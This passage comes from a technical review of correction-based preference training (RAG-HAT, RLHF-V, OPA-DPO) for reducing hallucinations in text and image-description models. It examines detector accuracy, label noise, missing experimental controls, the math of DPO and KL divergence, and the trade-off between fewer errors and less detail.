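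The rewrites may also change more than is needed to correct the errors. GPT-4 is allowed to rewrite parts of the answer for coherence, which is useful when a later sentence depends on the error but also permits changes unrelated to accuracy. The tables in *RAG-HAT* don't report the edit distance between originals and rewrites. When GPT-4 repaired clinical summaries, it changed a good deal of the wording despite a limit on added words, so an instruction to edit lightly is weak evidence that the edits were light.

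### How accurate is the detector?

*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) lists the RAG-HAT detector's scores on RAGTruth's news summaries. The table shows them beside the scores of two detectors that Niu and colleagues tested. Precision is the share of flagged summaries that the annotators also marked as faulty, recall is the share of faulty summaries that the detector flagged, and F1 combines the two.

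| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 31.5% | 97.6% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 64.0% | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| RAG-HAT's detector (Llama-3-8B) | 77% | 59% | 67% |

These figures mean that for every 100 faulty summaries, the RAG-HAT detector finds 59 and also flags about 18 others in which the annotators found no error. Summaries are probably its hardest task, since Niu and colleagues' trained detector scored 88.1% F1 on business descriptions and 68.2% on question answering.

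Correcting an answer requires locating the faulty words, which is harder than detecting that the answer contains an error. Niu and colleagues' trained detector found only 50.2% of the hallucinated text across all tasks, and 55.6% of the text it marked was hallucinated. Human annotators also agreed less often about where the errors were (78.8%) than about whether an answer contained any (91.8%). Song and colleagues' detector works on whole sentences, which makes errors easier to locate, but GPT-4 must then find the exact phrase from the description.

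The original labels also miss many errors. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, rechecked the RAGTruth test answers and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the first annotators had. They also cite an earlier re-annotation of 408 answers, which raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. A detector trained on the original labels learns from many unsupported statements marked as fine, and a test on those labels overstates its recall. If there are 168 faulty summaries for every 100 that the first annotators marked, the RAG-HAT detector found at most 77 of the 168, or 46%, counting every apparent false alarm as a real error.

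Prompted models tend to make the opposite mistake, flagging text that is correct. GPT-4 Turbo caught nearly every faulty summary in the table, but more than two thirds of those it flagged had no marked error. *LEMON* (2026) describes the same tendency in a model judge used to label new answers to RAGTruth prompts. Most of the judge's mistakes were false alarms, and clear misses were rare in the sample checked. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's apparent false alarms may be errors that the annotators overlooked, but a developer still has to choose between a detector that misses many errors and one that flags many correct statements.

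### What detector mistakes do to a pair

Both kinds of mistake create label noise, meaning that the pair's labels reward something false or penalize something true. The damage depends on where in the pair the mistakes occur.

The ultrasound passage also gives 17 weeks as the earliest reliable time to check the baby's sex. A model might write, "You can check the sex from 15 weeks. For the best pictures, book a 3D scan between 20 and 32 weeks." Both sentences are wrong. If the detector catches only the first, GPT-4 changes 15 to 17 and leaves the second sentence in the chosen response, where it appears to be part of a correct answer.

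The missed error appears in both the corrected and the rejected response, so DPO may raise or lower its probability, as with any text the two responses share after an edit. This partial protection is lost when GPT-4 rewrites loosely. If it changes the second sentence to "A 3D scan at 20 to 32 weeks gives the best pictures", training rewards a new wording of the same error.

If the model correctly wrote "17 weeks" but the detector flagged it and GPT-4 replaced it with "later in pregnancy", DPO would lower the probability of a supported statement. This would happen in the edited span, where the training signal is most concentrated. Precise edits therefore limit the harm from errors the detector misses, but not from false alarms.

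The pipeline has one safeguard against false alarms. Song and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to repeat the answer unchanged if no modification is needed, which would give two identical responses and no training signal. A false alarm therefore affects training only if GPT-4 changes the answer. Missed errors have no equally direct second check, because GPT-4's task is to fix the errors in the report.

### Excess caution

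Corrections based on retrieved documents tend to teach a model to avoid unsupported statements by saying less, rather than by reading the documents more carefully. In RAGTruth, baseless statements were much more common than statements that contradicted the documents, especially in question answering. If a model gives the wrong week for a scan, the editor can substitute the right one from the passage. But the documents contain no replacement for an invented payment policy, so the natural repair is to delete it. Over thousands of such pairs, the chosen answers make fewer claims than the rejected ones. False alarms, in which GPT-4 deletes or weakens a supported statement, further encourage the model to say less.

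Song and colleagues argue in their slides that treating "not hallucinating" as a simple preference is too rigid, because it demands that a model always be correct. Their remedy, overly cautious penalization (OCP), accounts for 4,551 of the 19,721 pairs (23%). It is meant to discourage needless caution, so that the model can't satisfy the training objective merely by avoiding claims. One of their example answers suggests studying or working abroad to learn a language quickly and cites a passage for the advice. Dropping supported advice like this would make the answer less useful without making it more accurate.

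Song and colleagues report a 2.6% difference when they remove OCP and conclude that the penalty works. The difference is small, and removing OCP also removes almost a quarter of the training pairs. Replacing those pairs with 4,551 ordinary corrections would separate the effect of OCP from the effect of having more data.

Another part of the pipeline may work against OCP. Even when the detector finds no hallucination, it produces "defensive advice", a list of points that a reader might mistake for errors. The rewriting model can use this advice to make individual sentences more rigorous, without adding sentences or information. If the revised answer becomes the chosen response, as it does for faulty answers, training rewards extra care about statements that were already supported. Some of that care is valuable, such as replacing "always" with "usually" where the source says "usually", but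 it could plausibly also teach the model to hedge.

Excess caution is easy to overlook because a model can score better by saying less, as with FActScore. Lakara and colleagues found that faithfulness, the share of a summary's statements that the source supports, tends to be higher in shorter summaries, so they average faithfulness with a completeness score.

Finlayson, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training an LLM for RAG?*, show how large the distortion can be. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on its own answers, keeping those that matched a human-written answer and substituting a refusal when none did. Accuracy on the questions the model attempted rose from 73.8% to 80.1% because it got better at choosing which ones to answer. But it also refused seven percentage points more questions, so its accuracy on all questions fell from 68.2% to 67.9%.

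DPO on the same model's samples gave lower accuracy on attempted questions, at 77.1%, but it raised accuracy on all questions to 72.7% and cut refusals by two points. So preference training doesn't always make a model too cautious, although these pairs came from ranked samples rather than corrections.

### The gain and its missing controls

Song and colleagues report that Qwen1.5-4B hallucinated less and gave better answers after training. Both results depend on automatic judgments. They measure the hallucination rate with a true-or-false check of each sentence, using the same definition of hallucination as the detector's training. Errors that both the detector and the evaluator miss would remain after training and not be counted in the test.

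To assess answer quality, a language model compares two answers and chooses the better one or declares a tie. It judges how accurately each answer reflects the details of the instruction and how well each follows the instruction's guidelines. Neither criterion directly measures whether an answer includes everything useful in the documents, so the comparison may not detect a moderate loss of detail.

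The only baseline in *RAG-HAT* is regeneration, in which the system discards an answer when the detector finds a hallucination and asks the model for another. This is a sensible comparison for a company deciding what to deploy, but it doesn't show why training on the pairs helped. The paper has no control model trained on ranked samples and none fine-tuned on the rewrites alone, so its results don't show that correction caused the gain.

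The fine-tuning control matters because the rewrites may help just as examples of good answers. Lakara and colleagues ran such a control with Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, using accurate summaries paired with copies that had errors injected. Fine-tuning used only the accurate summaries, while DPO used both. The table gives faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | DPO |
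|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO clearly beats fine-tuning on the accurate summaries only in the smaller models. At three billion parameters or more, the two methods score the same, though the larger models had little room left to improve. Qwen1.5-4B comes from an older generation and was trained on different pairs, so it is unclear where it fits on this scale. But without the control, most of RAG-HAT's gain may have come from showing the model GPT-4's rewrites.

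The ranking control would have been easy to build, since the detector already existed. Niu and colleagues used their own detector to choose between answers from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, keeping whichever had fewer detected errors. This cut the share of hallucinated answers from 52.4% to 41.1%. Accepting only answers with no detected errors cut it to 19.3%, but left 122 of the 450 prompts without an acceptable answer. *RAG-HAT* could have ranked several Qwen answers by detected errors to make pairs for DPO, then compared equal numbers of ranked and corrected pairs on the same prompts.

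Finlayson and colleagues' results suggest that the ranked pairs would have been competitive. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on its own selected answers raised its accuracy on attempted questions from 75.9% to 80.6%, and DPO on its ranked answers raised it to 81.1%. In preliminary tests, DPO with human-written answers as the chosen responses and the model's own as the rejected ones badly damaged accuracy on every question-answering task, probably because the human answers were too unlike the model's. A light correction of Qwen's own answer should avoid that problem, but a rewritten GPT or Llama answer might not.

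*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) describes a later pipeline for answering from supplied documents. It generates six kinds of answer to each question, some of them copied closely from the source, and filters them for faithfulness, relevance and fluency. A language model then ranks the remaining answers by the severity of their errors. Each question yields about five preference pairs. The close copying keeps the wording near the documents without an editor, but the responses in a pair can again differ in much more than their errors.

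## Human corrections of image descriptions: RLHF-V

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct only the false parts of a model's answers. SALT's physicians, by contrast, could change anything they disliked in a draft, and language models wrote most of the other corrections described so far. Yu, Yao and colleagues also made the fullest case for why corrections limited to false parts should work better than rankings, and designed a version of DPO to use them.

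The model in RLHF-V receives an image and a question and answers in text. A hallucination is a statement that doesn't match the image, such as a mention of a second dog when the photo shows only one. As with summaries, the model's input contains the evidence, although the model may not perceive it accurately.

### The corrections

Muffin, a model that combines an image encoder with the 13-billion-parameter language model Vicuna, answered about 1,400 prompts. Some prompts came from an existing training set, and GPT-4 wrote others to elicit detailed descriptions. Human annotators then rewrote the hallucinated segments in its answers. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments.

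Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, attributes for 10.0%, actions for 5.3% and other errors for 6.8%. The natural way to correct an invented object is usually to delete it, as with invented details in answers based on documents.

Training on the corrections took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs, but the human work is harder to repeat. In *RLAIF-V*, a later paper from largely the same group, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say the high cost of this work makes it difficult to collect corrections for each new model.

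### Why a correction might teach more than a ranking

Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a chosen and a rejected response into three parts:

$$Y=Y_p+Y_s+Y_n$$

Here $Y_p$ is the behavior people want, such as accuracy. $Y_s$ is a shallow bias, a pattern such as more frequent use of certain words that correlates with the chosen responses but isn't why people prefer them. $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. A model that learns $Y_s$ can do well in training without becoming more accurate. $Y_n$ doesn't bias the model, but it makes $Y_p$ harder to learn, so training needs more data.

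Two sampled descriptions can differ in all three ways. Annotators often can't agree which is better overall, and even the preferred one may be wrong. The conference version, *RLHF-V* (2024), gives the example of two descriptions of a clock tower. Both give the wrong time, 15:26, and they differ in how they describe the flags, so ranking them can't teach the model to read the clock. An annotator who corrects a description puts in the right time and leaves the other wording unchanged, so in theory the original and the correction differ only in $Y_p$.

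An experiment at Apple supports the part of this argument about irrelevant differences. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) started from VLFeedback, a dataset of answers from 12 models that GPT-4V had ranked. They kept highly ranked answers as the chosen responses, but replaced each rejected answer with a copy of the chosen one to which GPT-4 had added errors. They trained LLaVA 1.6-7B, an open image-and-text model, separately on 5,000 pairs of each kind. The altered pairs gave a better hallucination score (3.33, against 3.00 for the ranked pairs) and a better helpfulness score (86.7 against 83.1), but the score on a test of visual knowledge and reasoning fell from 43.2 to 38.0. The altered pairs were made by adding errors rather than correcting them, but like corrected pairs they consist of two nearly identical texts.

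The evidence is weaker for the claim that corrections exclude shallow biases. Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models to pick the better response in a pair, using either the RLHF-V corrections or POVID, a dataset of pairs in which one response contains injected errors. They tested each reward model on held-out pairs from both datasets, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Reward model's training data | Accuracy on RLHF-V corrections | Accuracy on POVID's planted errors |
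|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 86% | 12% |
| POVID | 24% | 99% |

A reward model that had learned to check the image should do reasonably well on both datasets. These models did far worse than chance on the other dataset, so they must have learned a cue that favors the worse text there. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that they learned to recognize edited text, which is the better text in a corrected pair but the worse one in an injected-error pair. Length or the number of objects mentioned could produce the same pattern. Whatever the cue was, human corrections apparently contain a shallow bias of their own, which a model trained with DPO could also learn.

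### Dense DPO

An ordinary preference loss gives every word in a response equal weight. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) makes a similar complaint about newer reinforcement-learning methods that reward whole responses, since the hallucinated part is often a small fraction of an otherwise faithful text. Yu and colleagues' remedy, dense direct preference optimization, replaces the log-probability of a response with a weighted average:

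$$\log\pi(y\mid x)\;\to\;\frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{t\in U}\log p_t+\gamma\sum_{t\in C}\log p_t\Bigr],\qquad N=|U|+\gamma|C|$$

Here $U$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $C$ is the set of corrected ones, and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given everything before it. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma=5$ and $\beta=0.5$. Dividing by $N$ is meant to stop longer responses from getting higher scores.

Suppose the model writes "A cat sleeps beside two red cups" and an annotator changes "two" to "three". If each word is one token, $N=6+5=11$, so the corrected word has 5/11 of the weight (45%) instead of 1/7 (14%). Suppose also that training doubles the probability of "three", halves that of "two" and changes nothing else.

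| Scoring rule | Margin | Loss with $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | $\log 4=1.386$ | 0.405 |
| Normalized by length, equal weights | $\log 4/7=0.198$ | 0.645 |
| Dense DPO | $5\log 4/11=0.630$ | 0.548 |

Dense DPO raises the corrected words' share of the margin but makes the margin smaller than under ordinary DPO. Dividing by $N$ works like lowering $\beta$, so the model has to move further from the reference model to reach the same loss, especially in longer answers. If the corrections in a 64-word answer covered five words, $N$ would be 84, and those five words would have only 30% of the weight.

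Normalization also has a side effect when an edit changes the response's length. The shared prefix normally cancels out of the DPO loss, but here its contribution is divided by a different $N$ in each response. If the annotator deletes an invented object, the chosen response has the smaller $N$, so the loss falls slightly when everything before the deletion becomes more probable, including any error the annotator missed.

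### What caused the improvement

Before preference training, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions about images with human-written answers. They also stopped randomly cropping training images, because a crop can remove an object that the text mentions. The table shows the percentage of answers with hallucinations at each stage. The first four columns are based on 146 questions, for which human annotators marked the errors in the answers. The last column is based on the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench, for which people also judged the answers.

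| Model | Any error | Objects | Positions | Numbers | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuned on VQAv2 | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 58.3 |
| The same, then ordinary DPO on corrections | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 54.2 |
| The same, then dense DPO on corrections | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 52.1 |

The paper's headline 34.8% reduction in hallucinations applies only to objects (from 33.6% to 21.9%). The share of answers with any error fell by 26%, and half of that drop came from the VQAv2 stage, before the model was trained on any corrections.

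The models in the second and third rows share the same fine-tuning and differ only in DPO on the corrections, so comparing them isolates the effect of that training. With DPO, the number of answers with any error fell from 95 to 84 out of 146, and the number with object errors fell from 50 to 32. The drop in object errors is more convincing, and annotators had also corrected objects most often. But the comparison includes no other kind of preference training, so it can't show that corrections work better than rankings.

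Dense DPO produced three fewer faulty answers than ordinary DPO. It did better on positions, worse on numbers and the same on objects. With so few questions, that is little evidence for the new loss. Going by the formulas, the ablation also removes the extra weight and the length normalization together, so it can't show which one mattered. Restoring the image cropping had a larger effect than changing the loss, raising the final error rate from 55.5% to 59.6%.

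The gain looks bigger on Object HalBench, which checks detailed descriptions for common objects that aren't in the image. The share of faulty descriptions fell from 50.5% for Muffin to 12.2% for the final model. This drop combines the effects of all the changes.

Yu and colleagues also examined errors that come from association, such as reporting a person whenever the image shows a street. In four familiar kinds of scene, the final model's error rate on common objects was 1.7 points above its average, compared with 5.0 for GPT-4V and 9.2 for LLaVA 1.5. They attribute the smaller gap to the corrections. But the comparison doesn't include the base model, Muffin, which may already have been less prone to such errors.

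### Two hundred corrections against 2,200 rankings

When Yu and colleagues replaced their corrections with 2,200 human rankings about hallucination from LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier project, the resulting model had about the same hallucination rate as one trained on just 200 corrections. With more corrections, both the hallucination rate and the number of hallucinated segments kept falling quickly, and the researchers expected further gains beyond the 1,400 corrections they had.

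This test changes several things at once. The corrected answers came from Muffin, the model being trained, before its VQAv2 stage, whereas the ranked answers came from LLaVA. The prompts and annotators also differed. Corrections may be ten times as efficient, but some of the advantage could come from showing Muffin its own mistakes, which ranking Muffin's samples would also do. A cleaner test would have annotators rank two Muffin answers to each of the 1,400 prompts, ideally for as many hours as the corrections took.

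The comparison with the finished LLaVA-RLHF model is even less controlled. LLaVA-RLHF used 10,000 rankings, a different base model and a different training algorithm (reinforcement learning with a separate reward model). It made errors in 72.6% of answers, compared with 55.5% for RLHF-V, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the form of the feedback.

### Fewer errors and less detail

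As with FActScore, a model can score better on these tests by saying less. GPT-4V named 2.1 times as many objects per answer as the RLHF-V model, yet the two had similar shares of faulty descriptions on Object HalBench (13.6% for GPT-4V and 12.2% for RLHF-V). Yu and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's ability to give more detail at a similar error rate mainly to its higher image resolution and stronger language model.

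They then tried to teach their model to write more detailed descriptions by fine-tuning it on 1,200 descriptions from GPT-4V. It mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of answers with any error rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly higher than the original Muffin's. The model had learned to give details that it couldn't see reliably. This is the visual counterpart of training a model on unfamiliar facts.

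The final model's helpfulness scores were mixed compared with those of Muffin, its base model. It scored higher for informativeness on MMHal-Bench (40.0 against 33.4) and for conversation on LLaVA Bench (93.1 against 89.3), but lower for detailed description (75.3 against 79.7) and complex reasoning (91.6 against 97.7). Yu and colleagues call the overall result comparable to Muffin's.

Yang and colleagues later listed the same three LLaVA Bench scores for RLHF-V under a different base model, LLaVA 1.5-13B. The average of 86.7 looks like an improvement over that model's 82.9. But the scores are identical to those of the Muffin-based model, and Muffin's own average was higher, at 88.9.

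A retest by Amirloo and colleagues found a clearer downside. They trained LLaVA 1.6-7B with ordinary DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three public datasets. Higher is better in every column, and the last column gives the share of an image's known objects that the model's description mentions.

| Training data | Hallucination score | Helpfulness | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
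| VLFeedback (ranked answers) | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0% |
| POVID (planted errors) | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8% |
| RLHF-V (human corrections) | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7% |

Training on the corrections gave the best hallucination score and the worst scores on the other two measures, as would be expected if many of the corrections were deletions. It also lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions about which objects an image contains, from 86.4% to 84.4%. Saying less can't directly explain that drop, so the training may also have made the model's judgments slightly worse.

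The datasets differ in their images, prompts and writers as well as in the form of the pairs. The annotators also corrected answers that LLaVA 1.6-7B didn't write, so the pairs aren't strictly corrections of this model's own errors.

### When the mistakes belong to other models

The released dataset has grown since the original experiment. According to its project page, *Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback*, it now has about 5,700 corrections and covers artworks, landmarks and text in images as well as everyday scenes. Muffin generated 38.7% of the original answers, the first LLaVA generated 28.8%, and three other models generated the rest, so most developers who use the data are training their models on other models' mistakes.

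Yu and colleagues had already trained LLaVA on their first dataset, which contained corrections of Muffin's answers. This cut LLaVA's hallucination rate by 5.9% in relative terms. The DPO stage alone had cut Muffin's rate by 15%.

*RLAIF-V* describes a more direct test on LLaVA 1.5-7B, which generated none of the answers in the dataset. One version of the model trained on the human corrections. A second trained on new LLaVA 1.5 answers to the same prompts, which a larger model ranked by counting false claims. A third trained on pairs of LLaVA 1.5's own rejected answers and the human-corrected texts, with the corrected texts as the chosen answers. The table gives results on Object HalBench.

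| Training pairs | Descriptions with invented objects | Object mentions that were false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 27.8% |
| Human corrections of other models' answers | 28.5% | 12.3% |
| LLaVA 1.5's own answers, ranked | 10.1% | 4.7% |
| Human-corrected text chosen, LLaVA 1.5's own answer rejected | 25.7% | 11.8% |

The human corrections still cut the share of faulty descriptions almost in half, but the model's own ranked answers did much better. The third version performed far worse than ranking even though its chosen texts were more accurate than LLaVA 1.5's own best answers. The paper attributes this to "non-robust shallow patterns" introduced by the human-corrected texts, the same kind of bias that corrections were supposed to exclude. Here the two responses came from different writers, so they differed in much more than the corrected facts.

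The paper also blames a mismatch in errors. Across eight types of question, LLaVA 1.5's hallucination scores had almost no correlation with Muffin's or the first LLaVA's (about −0.1 for each). Eight data points can't establish much, but the explanation is plausible. (Yang and colleagues raise a further objection, that the annotators' words are themselves off-policy.)

Amirloo and colleagues obtained a milder version of this result with LLaVA 1.6-7B. They kept the RLHF-V prompts but had the model sample new answers throughout training, and a 34-billion-parameter model chose the better one. The hallucination score was almost the same as with the full set of human corrections (3.27 against 3.26). Helpfulness was higher (79.7 against 70.6), and the model mentioned more of the known objects (68.1% against 64.3%).

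Neither retest includes human corrections of the trained model's own answers, so neither shows that ranking works better than correction when both start from the same mistakes. In *RLAIF-V*, combining the human corrections with ranked samples reduced hallucinations more than using the ranked samples alone.

Later methods try to avoid collecting new annotations for every model. The survey *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes SENTINEL, which uses automatic detectors to build preference pairs one sentence at a time, so that training can stop an early error from leading to others. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) has the model correct itself, so both the mistakes and the replacement words are its own.

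## Whether corrected responses count as on-policy: OPA-DPO

The strongest objection to corrected pairs is that DPO may be unable to learn the corrected response, however accurate, because the model didn't write all of it. Yang and colleagues raise this objection for image-description models. They agree that corrections are preferable to planted errors and ranked samples, but classify the chosen responses in RLHF-V and similar datasets as off-policy. Their method, On-Policy Alignment (OPA-DPO), keeps the corrections but fine-tunes the model on them first, so the corrected text is no longer improbable when DPO begins.

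### The argument from KL divergence

Yang and colleagues use the loose sense of "on-policy", in which the reference model only has to give a response more than a small threshold probability. Their objection to less probable responses rests on the KL divergence from the reference model, which the objective behind DPO penalizes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

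If the reference model gives a corrected response zero probability and the trained model gives it any probability at all, the divergence between the two models is infinite, and no finite reward can offset it. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) states that the divergence is infinite whenever the trained model gives probability to anything outside the reference model's support, meaning the set of responses to which the reference model gives nonzero probability. Yang and colleagues extend this result to probabilities near zero, and on that basis claim that DPO can never learn such responses.

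The extension doesn't hold, because a language model gives every text at least some probability. For any positive probability the penalty is finite, and it grows slowly as the probability shrinks. Suppose the reference model gives Lindqvist's true date, 1907, a probability of $q$. For the ideal solution to raise that to one half, the reward for 1907 has to exceed the reward for every other continuation by

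$$\beta\,\log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the required reward is 0.39 for $q=0.02$ and 1.38 for $q=10^{-6}$. The second date is 20,000 times rarer but requires only about 3.5 times the reward.

DPO also never computes the divergence during training. Its loss uses only the probability ratios of the responses in the dataset, so a large divergence can't directly block an update.

A milder version of the objection has better support. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines when DPO matches the reinforcement-learning objective it comes from. Its error bound stays small only if the reference model does not assign extremely low probabilities to the training responses. Low probability therefore weakens a guarantee but does not make learning impossible. However, the model's own long samples also have tiny probabilities, so such a bound is little help in judging whether a lightly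 corrected response is worse than a sampled one.

### The gradient argument

Yang and colleagues also explain how they think DPO fails in practice. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla\ell=-\beta\,w\,\bigl[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\bigr],\qquad w=\sigma(-\beta M)$$

where $M$ is the margin from earlier. Before training $M=0$, so $w=0.5$. They argue that the first update multiplies the probability of an off-policy response by a large factor, which makes $M$ large and drives $w$ towards zero. Learning then stops while the response is still far too rare for the model to produce it.

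*P²-DPO* goes further and claims that $w$ is close to zero from the start, because the chosen response's reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, becomes infinite as the denominator approaches zero. But the numerator equals the denominator when training starts, so the reward is then zero.

Yang and colleagues' version is more plausible, but it doesn't fit a one-word edit. With $\beta=0.1$, $w$ falls to 0.05 only when the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one has grown by a factor of about six trillion. A date that starts with a probability of one in a million can become at most a million times more likely. If 1907 gained all of that and the probability of 1912 stayed fixed, $w$ would still be 0.20, or 40% of its initial value. Training would still be updating the model when it already wrote the true date almost every time.

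In a long rewrite, however, small gains multiply. If each token of a 150-token response becomes just 22% more probable, the whole response becomes about ten trillion times more probable and $w$ drops to 0.05. Small gains on many words, most of them unrelated to accuracy, can therefore use up the training signal before the factual words have changed much. This can happen with any long chosen response, but it matters most when the factual words start out improbable.

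### How improbable is a light correction?

In the Lindqvist example, the reference model gives 1912 a probability of 0.40 and 1907 a probability of 0.02. If the suffix is equally likely after both dates, the corrected biography is one twentieth as probable as the original. That difference is small for a 150-token text, since the probabilities of two samples of that length can easily differ by a factor of thousands. Any probability threshold low enough to include most of the model's own biographies would probably include this correction too.

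The definition is too lenient here because it averages over words that the model doesn't need to learn. The correction could pass the threshold even if the model initially gave 1907, the word that matters, a probability of one in a million. Measuring the probability of the edited span alone, given the text before it, would be more useful.

Yang and colleagues took 200 responses that GPT-4V had significantly revised and measured the average log-probability per token under each model. DPO without prior fine-tuning barely changed the distribution of these averages. This supports their claim for heavy revisions, but the averages don't isolate the corrected words. A one-word repair could go from rare to common without changing a 100-token average much.

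### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

OPA-DPO starts with 4,800 prompts and images from the RLAIF-V dataset. The model to be trained, LLaVA 1.5 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, answers each prompt. GPT-4V then compares the answer with the image and a reference answer, scores each sentence from 1 to 4 for accuracy, and revises the faulty sentences, changing as little as possible.

The revisions aren't always minimal. In one description of a living room, the model mentioned a potted plant that was actually a vase of flowers. GPT-4V corrected this, but also added "with flowers" to the next sentence, which mentioned a vase, and wrote a new sentence about a Christmas tree the model had left out. Some of GPT-4V's feedback on that image was wrong.

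The model then goes through two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the revised and reference answers. The fine-tuned model becomes the new reference model for DPO, so a corrected word that had a 2% probability before fine-tuning might have a 30% probability when DPO begins. FactTune and FENCE also fine-tune before DPO.

The DPO stage has three parts. The first trains the model to prefer the revised answer, and separately the reference answer, to the original. The second trains it to assign the same accurate answer a higher probability when given the real image than when 30% of the pixels are masked. The third is an anchor to counter likelihood displacement, which Yang and colleagues had observed in their own runs.

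OPA-DPO also weights sentences by their accuracy scores, with the stated aim of concentrating training on the errors. The published weights do the opposite, giving an accurate sentence 2.5 and a totally wrong one 1.0. Removing these weights, along with similar ones in the image part, raised the 7B model's hallucination rate by one point, so the weighting made little difference.

### What the fine-tuning adds

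The main ablation tests each stage with and without the other. For AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with detailed object annotations, the table gives the percentage of descriptions with at least one hallucination. For Object HalBench, it gives the percentage of 300 descriptions with invented objects. The last row is calculated from the others and shows the result to expect if each stage removed the same share of errors whether or not the other had come first.

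| Training of LLaVA 1.5 | AMBER, 7B | AMBER, 13B | Object HalBench, 7B | Object HalBench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 31.8 | 55.7 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 21.4 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 23.0 | 32.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| Expected from independent effects | 15.1 | 18.5 | 11.6 | 20.1 |

DPO without the remedy still cut the 7B model's AMBER rate by about a third and its Object HalBench rate by more than half. Training on these pairs clearly helps, even when the chosen responses are supposedly unlearnable. But the model may not have learned the corrections, because it could have improved just by making the rejected text less probable. At 13B the gain was much smaller, and doubling the data from 2,400 to 4,800 samples made the AMBER result slightly worse (25.6 to 27.5).

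If off-policy text limits DPO, fine-tuning should make the DPO stage more effective, and the combination should beat the prediction in the last row. It does in three of the four columns, most clearly at 13B. The exception is the 7B model on Object HalBench, which did slightly worse than predicted. The two stages therefore seem to reinforce each other, but at 7B most of the improvement is what we would expect from combining their separate effects.

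### Other explanations for the gain

Some of the benefit attributed to making corrections on-policy may come from extra examples of good answers. The fine-tuning stage uses the reference answers alongside the corrections, and no version of the experiment fine-tunes on the corrections alone. Yang and colleagues call the reference answers "ground truth", but they are the preferred answers from RLAIF-V, a dataset of ranked, model-written responses.

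The comparison with ranked samples is also less clear because OPA-DPO trains on RLAIF-V's winning answers, so it combines corrections with the results of ranking. At 7B, OPA-DPO has a lower AMBER rate than the RLAIF-V model (11.6 against 16.2) with less than a third of the data. But RLAIF-V did better on MMHal-Bench, with hallucinations in 38% of answers against 45%, and mentioned more of the objects in the AMBER images.

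The image part and the anchor account for less of the improvement. Fine-tuning followed by DPO, without either component, gave AMBER rates of 16.2 at 7B and 16.7 at 13B, still well below the rates for DPO alone. The two components mainly improved stability. Without the image part, 15.7% of the 7B model's descriptions ended in repeated words or sentences, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

The amount of training is harder to rule out. The fine-tuning stage used a peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, twenty times that of the DPO stage. Yang and colleagues measured how far each stage moved the model, using the average KL divergence per token on the 200 heavily revised responses:

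| Stage | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, starting from the original model | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Fine-tuning, starting from the original model | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| Both stages together | 0.371 | 0.261 |

They take the small value in the first row as a sign that the KL constraint prevents DPO from reaching the revised responses. The third row is evidence against this. Fine-tuning had made those responses more probable, which should have removed the obstacle, yet DPO moved the model even less than in the first row. A low learning rate would explain both rows. The third row also shows that a small shift can have a large effect, because that DPO stage halved the 7B model's AMBER rate.

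A simple control would be to run DPO alone at several higher learning rates. If one of them matched the two-stage result, the original problem would have been too little training. A second control would be to fine-tune the model on accurate answers sampled from itself, then run DPO on the same corrected pairs. This would show whether the new reference model needs to be trained on the corrections or only needs to be more accurate.

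### Saying less

The final models also describe less of the image. AMBER's coverage score is the share of an image's annotated objects that a description mentions. The 7B model's coverage rose from 51.6% to 52.8% after fine-tuning, then fell to 47.9% after DPO. DPO without the fine-tuning lowered it to 48.0%, so the loss comes from DPO. The 13B model followed the same pattern, rising from 51.9% to 54.1% and then falling to 48.3%.

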